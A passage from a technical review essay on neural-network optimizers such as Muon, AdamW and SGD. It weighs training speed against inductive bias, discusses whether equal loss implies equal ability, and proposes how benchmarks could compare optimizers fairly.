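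The weakest directions may not be needed for speed. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026) found that models with 77 to 354 million weights did about as well as with full Muon when the optimizer orthogonalized only the strongest half of the update's directions and dropped the rest. They did much worse than with full Muon when it kept only the strongest tenth.

The disagreement over the best power therefore seems to be about small differences in loss. Training is fast as long as the update limits movement along the strongest directions and still moves along many others, so designers have some freedom to choose the singular values for another purpose. But the evidence is mainly about loss. Shumaylov and colleagues do not establish that a model trained with Kaon finds the same shared rules as one trained with Muon, or relies on the same spurious features.

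### Switching optimizers and adding noise

Another option is to use different optimizers at different stages of training. In 2017, Keskar and Socher proposed switching from Adam to SGD to improve generalisation. Dong and Sawin pretrained models with Muon and changed the power from 0 to 1/3 for the last 500 steps. The validation loss dropped after the switch at every model size they tried. They attribute this to the switch lowering the learning rate in weak directions only. The switch is easy to make because the momentum carries over unchanged.

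*Muon Under Gradient Noise and the Limits of Orthogonalization Near Optima* (Xie, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for switching fully from Muon to SGD with momentum. Near a minimum, small-batch noise is much larger than the gradient, and Muon's average step becomes proportional to the gradient, as in SGD. But orthogonalization also adds random variation. In Xie's model, this raises the lowest loss that training can reach at every stable learning rate, and momentum reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. The analysis assumes Gaussian noise and a simple bowl-shaped loss.

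Late switches like these can reduce noise, but they come too late to change which patterns the network learned first. To restore that order, the early updates have to change. Small batches can do this without a new optimizer. When the noise is large, Jacobs and Burkholz's theory gives a component with current strength a and target s an average growth rate of

da/dt = √a × (s − a),

compared with a × (s − a) for GD, apart from constant factors. For strengths of 4 and 1, the weak component is about 17% learned when the strong one is half learned, close to the result for a power of 1/2. The order returns, but without GD's long plateaus. With more layers the separation becomes sharper, and in their simulation of 20 layers the components arrived clearly one after another. The theory needs noise that shrinks with the loss and affects all directions equally, whereas real small-batch noise is usually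 concentrated in a few directions.

Activating weights gradually is a more direct way to impose an order, but on the cycle task it helped only AdamW, and unreliably.

### What the designs cost

The largest speed-up over a well-tuned AdamW in Wen and colleagues' comparison was about 1.4. An optimizer with this speed-up needs 1/1.4, or 71%, of the original steps, so it saves about 29% of the compute if each step takes the same amount. SAM roughly doubles the compute per step, which would bring the total to about 1.43 times the original. At the speed-up of 1.1 that Wen and colleagues measured for models with 1.2 billion weights, the saving is only about 9%, which leaves much less room for extra computation in each step.

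| Addition to the faster optimizer | Total cost at a speed-up of 1.4 | Total cost at a speed-up of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| 11% more per step | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Twice the cost per step | 1.43 | 1.82 |

The middle row is for the version of HTMuon that needs less compute, whose overhead was about 6% in the smaller of two models and 11% in the larger. It can still save time overall, because Pang and colleagues reached roughly Muon's final perplexity in 0.64 hours instead of 0.67 with the smaller model, and in 1.32 hours instead of 1.40 with the larger. Muon^p and the sparsity preconditioner add almost no overhead per step, although the preconditioner would probably need more steps.

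SAM needn't run at every step. If a SAM step takes twice as much compute as an ordinary step, a speed-up of 1.4 allows SAM in up to 40% of the steps without exceeding the original total compute. A speed-up of 1.1 allows it in up to 10%. These figures assume that SAM doesn't change the number of steps. Whether such occasional use would preserve SAM's effect on forgetting needs a separate experiment.

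## Should optimizers be judged on inductive bias as well as speed?

Researchers usually call one optimizer better than another if it reaches a given loss with less computation. Pascanu and colleagues argue that this standard is incomplete because the optimizer also influences what a network learns. Their paper is mainly an argument with two small illustrations, so most of the evidence for and against their view comes from other work. That work includes controlled experiments on artificial text and share prices, and studies of language models with up to 72 billion weights.

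### The argument

The case that Pascanu and colleagues make has roughly four premises.

1. A neural network's loss has many minima, and optimizers that take different paths can end at different ones.
2. Networks at these minima can differ in ways that matter, such as how sparse they are or how much they forget when they learn something new.
3. Some properties that people want do not lower the training loss, so minimising the loss alone may not produce them.
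4. An optimizer can favour such properties, sometimes more easily than a change of architecture or data can.

They conclude that researchers should study which solutions existing optimizers favour, design some new ones to produce particular kinds of solutions, and stop judging optimizers only by speed. They don't want research on speed to end.

The first two premises have good support. For example, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam and Muon favour different margins. For the third, Pascanu and colleagues rely partly on an analogy with people, who break problems into parts because they have limited memory and computing ability. The Go program AlphaGo did not need to do this, which may be why its move 37 against Lee Sedol looked so alien. A network that only minimises a loss may likewise never develop reusable parts, even though these would help in new situations. The routing task is better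 evidence than this analogy, since SGD and Spectral GD both reached zero training error but only SGD's solution worked for new pairings. The fourth premise is the weakest, because nobody seems to have tested the paper's sparsity preconditioner, and the experiments on forgetting used small networks and handwritten digits.

Pascanu and colleagues also explain why speed became the usual measure. Critics of early neural networks doubted that methods using only local information could find good solutions. After training turned out to work well, studies suggested that large networks have an almost convex loss and that their local minima are about as good as the global one. If every minimum is good enough, only the speed of reaching one matters, and speed is also the standard measure in convex optimization. But even if all the minima had the same loss, the networks might not behave alike on new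 inputs.

### Representable and reachable functions

A network's architecture and size determine which functions it can represent. Training can reach only some of them, and the optimizer, the data and the rest of the training procedure determine which ones. Pascanu and colleagues give the example of recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Mathematicians have known since the 1990s that these networks can in principle carry out any computation. But gradients often shrink towards zero over many steps, so training may never find the weights for some of these computations.

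A model with one weight shows the difference. Suppose it must remember the number 1 for 100 steps by multiplying it by w at each step. The model can represent the solution, w = 1. If training starts at w = 0.5 with half the squared error as the loss, the output is about 10⁻³⁰ and the gradient is about −1.6 × 10⁻²⁸. With a learning rate of 0.1, GD would need more than 10²⁶ steps to make noticeable progress. Sign descent with steps of 0.01 reaches w = 1 in 50 steps. Adam as used in practice hardly changes w, because the gradient is far smaller than the constant in Adam's denominator.

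So one optimizer can reach a function in practice that another can't. Reaching fewer functions helps only if this leaves out bad solutions, and here GD doesn't reach the only good one.

### Why not change the model instead?

The sparsity preconditioner imitates a method that reparametrizes the model's weights. This suggests an objection, which Pascanu and colleagues raise themselves, that one could keep a standard optimizer and alter the model instead, since a change of optimizer can often be recast as a change of parametrization. *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning* (2026) takes this approach, designing parametrizations that make stochastic training favour chosen solutions without a penalty in the loss.

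Pascanu and colleagues don't dispute that both routes can work, and they recommend exploring both. Changing the optimizer may be simpler, and it avoids computing the rewritten weights every time the model runs during training. It is also an option for people who fine-tune a large pretrained model and can't change its architecture.

This seems a good reply, since the objection is only about where to put a bias. But it does mean that a bias depends on the model as well as the optimizer, so a benchmark result describes the two together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise calls a statement about an optimizer's implicit bias incomplete unless it specifies the parametrization and normalization. On the cycle task, for example, SGD's advantage disappeared when the experimenters added layer normalisation.

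### Should people choose biases by hand?

Another objection is that a network may learn better inductive biases from data than its designers can build in. Pascanu and colleagues reply that every training method has biases, whether or not anyone chose them, so it is better to understand them and use them deliberately.

The reply shows that biases are unavoidable, but not that deliberate ones are better. Muon's designers wanted speed, but its bias could still suit a task better than one designed for that task. Pascanu and colleagues ask how far sparse and localised representations are needed to generalise to new conditions. A designed bias should therefore have to pass the same tests as an accidental one, on data the designer didn't use.

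### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

If models with the same loss always had the same abilities, we could judge optimizers by speed alone. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best evidence that they do. They plotted the loss of more than 6,000 saved versions of language models on one dataset against their loss on another. Changing the pretraining data moved models onto a different curve, but changing the model's size, learning rate, weight decay or learning-rate schedule did not. Models trained on the same data that had the same loss on general text therefore also had similar losses on test questions. They conclude that developers can choose architectures and training settings for efficiency.

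But these experiments hardly tested the choice of optimizer. They used only Adam and AdamW, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues left out the Adam runs because most failed to converge. Models on nearly the same curve can also differ somewhat. A transformer and a model with a different architecture, Mamba, both reached a loss of 2.90 on held-out text of the kind used in pretraining, but on test questions the transformer's average loss was 4.04 and Mamba's was 3.88. Wen and colleagues compared many optimizers and found that accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, closely followed the loss. However, HellaSwag doesn't test for shared rules or spurious features.

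Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, showed that equal loss doesn't guarantee equal ability. They generated sentences from an artificial grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196. They trained transformers with 235 million weights to fill in missing words, then tested how well a linear classifier could recover parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from each model's internal representations.

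| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with an added goal of harming later performance | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the correct probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of correct probabilities has the best possible loss and the worst accuracy, so a model can predict missing words perfectly but represent sentences in a way that is hard to use for anything else. However, both transformers used AdamW, and the second did worse because the experimenters deliberately trained it to. The result shows that bad solutions exist at almost the same loss, but it doesn't show that any standard optimizer finds them.

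Hong Liu and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising after the loss had levelled off, by 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points on two datasets, while the solutions became flatter. Even a perfect model can't be certain of a missing word, so the gradients from small batches never disappear. Liu and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this noise moves SGD towards flatter solutions with the same loss.

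Pretraining loss and later performance can also conflict in ordinary training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained language models using AdamW with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them. For a model with a billion weights trained on 140 tokens per weight, the usual decay of 0.1 gave a lower pretraining loss than 0.3 or 1.0, but the model pretrained with 0.3 did best after fine-tuning on six reasoning tasks. For a model with 4 billion weights and a shorter training run, a decay of 1.0 was best by both measures. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared only decays of 0.033 and 0.1, so their study could easily have missed this effect.

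In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) compared SGD, Adam and Muon by training four kinds of network to forecast how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate. Networks with the same initial weights and order of data, but different optimizers, made forecasts that differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although their average errors differed by less than 0.7%. When the researchers used the forecasts to build share portfolios, the amount of trading varied by up to 58% among portfolios with similar risk-adjusted returns before trading costs.

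These optimizers clearly learned different functions with nearly the same error. But share prices are very noisy, and a simple linear model had a lower error than any of the networks, so the study can't show which optimizer learned more of the real structure.

The closest evidence for language models comes from *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026). Wen and colleagues had found almost no difference between AdamW and Muon on tests right after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights, using the same data mixture and amount of text as Wen and colleagues had for that size, and then fine-tuned them with AdamW on a broad set of instructions. After fine-tuning, the Muon-pretrained model averaged 24.7% on six tests and the AdamW-pretrained one 22.0%. Fine-tuning may have brought out a difference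 that the earlier tests missed, but the two studies used different tests and different settings for Muon, and didn't match the models' losses.

Loss therefore seems to predict average test scores well when the data and training method stay much the same. It is weaker evidence that models trained with different optimizers are interchangeable, and there is still no large comparison of language models trained to the same loss with SGD, Adam and Muon.

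### Are there cheaper ways to correct a bias?

Even if an optimizer has a harmful bias, replacing it may not be the best remedy. Raising the weight decay takes no extra computation and improved later performance in most of Han and colleagues' experiments. Better data can also help more than a new optimizer. On the Dominoes images, retraining only the last layer of the SGD-trained network improved accuracy in the worst group far more than switching to Adam did.

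The retraining worked because the experimenters knew about the misleading digit and had images in which it no longer predicted the label. Developers who know of a fault and have similar data should probably try retraining first. The choice of optimizer matters more for faults that nobody has noticed, because the optimizer's bias affects every feature.

Later training doesn't necessarily remove the effects of earlier training. Before reinforcement learning, the longer-trained models in Zhao's study solved 8.4% of the problems in a mathematics test if they were pretrained with Muon and 4.2% if they were pretrained with AdamW. After reinforcement learning with AdamW, they solved 11.3% and 7.6%, so most of the gap remained.

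### No bias suits every task

Dragutinović and colleagues found that SGD relied on a misleading pixel less than Muon did when the pixel was faint, but more when it was bright. Which optimizer does better depends on the brightness chosen, so a single ranking by quality of bias would mean little.

Speed rankings also depend on test conditions. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon and AdamW on two small language models and two image-classification tasks. When both optimizers processed the same data, Muon had the lower average loss over training in all four cases. When both had the same training time, Muon did better on images and AdamW did better on language. Speed benchmarks already have to state the conditions of each result, and comparisons of bias can do the same, for example by reporting how the ranking changes with the strength of a spurious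 feature.

### What would a fair comparison contain?

*Equal tuning.* Akhtar and colleagues tried 23 combinations of settings for each optimizer, then calculated how much worse the result would have been with fewer. With one combination chosen at random, Muon's average loss over training would have been 13.7% above the best in its set, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. With ten, the gaps would have been 0.7% and 0.1%. Testing few combinations therefore favoured AdamW. Even equal numbers of trials aren't entirely fair, because one set may cover the good settings better than the other. Evaluators also have to decide what to tune for, since Han's results show that the best settings for pretraining loss may not be the best after fine-tuning.

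Optimizers can be compared at equal compute, to see which model a developer gets for a given budget, or at equal loss, to see whether an optimizer has advantages beyond its speed. Stopping the faster run early is a poor way to match the loss, because its learning rate will still be high, and Wen and colleagues found that optimizers' rankings can change as the rate falls.

A better design would be to complete several runs of different lengths with each optimizer, then plot each test result against the final loss. If the points for all the optimizers lie on one curve, the loss explains the differences on that test. If an optimizer's points form a separate curve, its test results differ from the others' at the same loss. The same runs also allow the comparison at matched compute.

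Comparing optimizers requires several random seeds, because two runs with the same optimizer also produce different networks. Cortesi and colleagues compared 13 runs of each combination. For fully connected networks, the forecasts of two Adam runs differed by 0.040 on average, those of two Muon runs by 0.012, and those of one Adam and one Muon run by 0.054. The difference between optimizers was thus 1.35 times the larger same-optimizer difference, which is more than chance would explain. For transformers, the ratio was only 1.08, which chance could explain.

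*Changed conditions and rare cases.* Tests should report accuracy on rare classes separately, because an overall average can hide which classes benefit. In one of Akhtar's tasks, the most common class of image had about 100 times as many training examples as the rarest. Muon raised overall accuracy by 7.4 percentage points but accuracy on the rare classes by only 2.1. This is surprising because the linear theory suggests that rare classes should gain most from Muon. Tests should also include cases in which two features conflict, as in the pixel experiment, and combinations that never occur in training, as in the routing task.

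Qu and colleagues tuned their Muon- and Adam-pretrained models to get similar scores on a broad set of tests, but each model still fine-tuned better with its original optimizer. Zhao's larger study found that keeping the same optimizer did little to improve final test scores. In one of its experiments, doing so seemed to help when every run used the same learning rate, but not after the researchers tuned the rate for each optimizer combination.

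The kind of fine-tuning may explain some of this disagreement. Qu and colleagues found that Muon did worse than Adam, a close relative of AdamW, when they fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on mathematics alone. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a broad mixture of tasks, and Muon averaged 41.2% to AdamW's 38.2%. Keeping the same optimizer still reduced forgetting in Zhao's smaller models. An evaluation should therefore use both narrow and broad fine-tuning, tune the learning rate for every combination, and measure forgetting separately from performance on the new tasks.

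### What do current benchmarks measure?

Muon became popular largely through the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set loss in the least time. The AlgoPerf benchmark also measures the time to reach a set result, but it uses several tasks, fixed hardware and explicit tuning rules. Wen and colleagues ranked optimizers by how much text they needed to reach a given loss, and also reported accuracy on standard tests.

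Other comparisons of language-model training have a similar focus. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov and colleagues, 2025) examines efficiency, stability and final performance. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) reports the loss, training time and accuracy on four standard tests. Akhtar and colleagues also consider rare classes, but only for one image task.

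These measures favour optimizers that reach a low loss quickly and, in some cases, do well on standard tests. They give little or no credit for a useful bias, such as one that helps a model find a shared rule, ignore a spurious feature or forget less during fine-tuning. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends reporting performance on later tasks alongside the loss, because two optimizers can reach similar losses and still produce models that behave differently.

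Adding the missing tests to benchmarks needn't take much more compute, because pretraining usually accounts for most of it. Organisers could publish the final weights from every run so that other researchers can test and fine-tune them.

### When should speed decide?

The compute saved by a faster optimizer varies a great deal, so a developer choosing one faces uncertainty about the saving as well as about generalisation. In *PAN 2* (2026), a combination of Muon and AdamW needed 65% to 71% less computation than AdamW to train image models to the same loss, a speed-up of about three. For language models over a similar range of sizes, Wen and colleagues measured speed-ups that fell from 1.4 for the smallest to 1.1 for the largest. The *PAN 2* result comes from one run per setting, and the gap in loss was only 0.005 to 0.010. When the loss has almost stopped falling, a tiny improvement takes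 a lot of extra computation, so a large speed-up can correspond to a very small difference in quality.

The saving also depends on hardware and software. With the basic version of Muon that Akhtar and colleagues used, training processed data less than half as fast as with AdamW. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) developed an efficient version for large clusters and tested it on models with up to 72 billion weights. Muon and SOAP, another matrix-based optimizer, consistently beat AdamW and still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. Developers who need such large batches to keep thousands of chips busy may have little reason to consider AdamW.

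Suppose a training run costs $10 million with AdamW, and a faster optimizer would add 5 percentage points to the chance of a failure that costs $20 million. The added risk has an expected cost of $1 million. A 1.1x speed-up would save only about $0.9 million, but a 1.4x speed-up would save about $2.9 million, enough to justify the change. Nobody knows the real change in risk, and the faster optimizer might even reduce it, as Ruan and colleagues' results on damaged inputs suggest. It would therefore make sense to spend part of the expected saving on testing both optimizers in smaller models first.

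Speed should usually determine the choice of optimizer when data are plentiful, the model's inputs will be much like those in training, and mistakes are easy to find and fix. It should also determine the choice when the slower optimizer can't reach a competitive loss, as with ordinary SGD on language models, because a useful bias can't make up for failing to learn most of the data.

Inductive bias should count for more when many solutions fit the training data and the model will be used under different conditions. An example is a medical image classifier that will be used at a new hospital, especially if the rare cases are the dangerous ones. Training such a classifier often costs little compared with the harm from its errors, so even a large percentage saving in compute matters little. Bias should also decide the choice when the candidate networks have nearly the same loss, as in Cortesi's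 forecasts, where an investor could reasonably choose the network whose forecasts require less trading.
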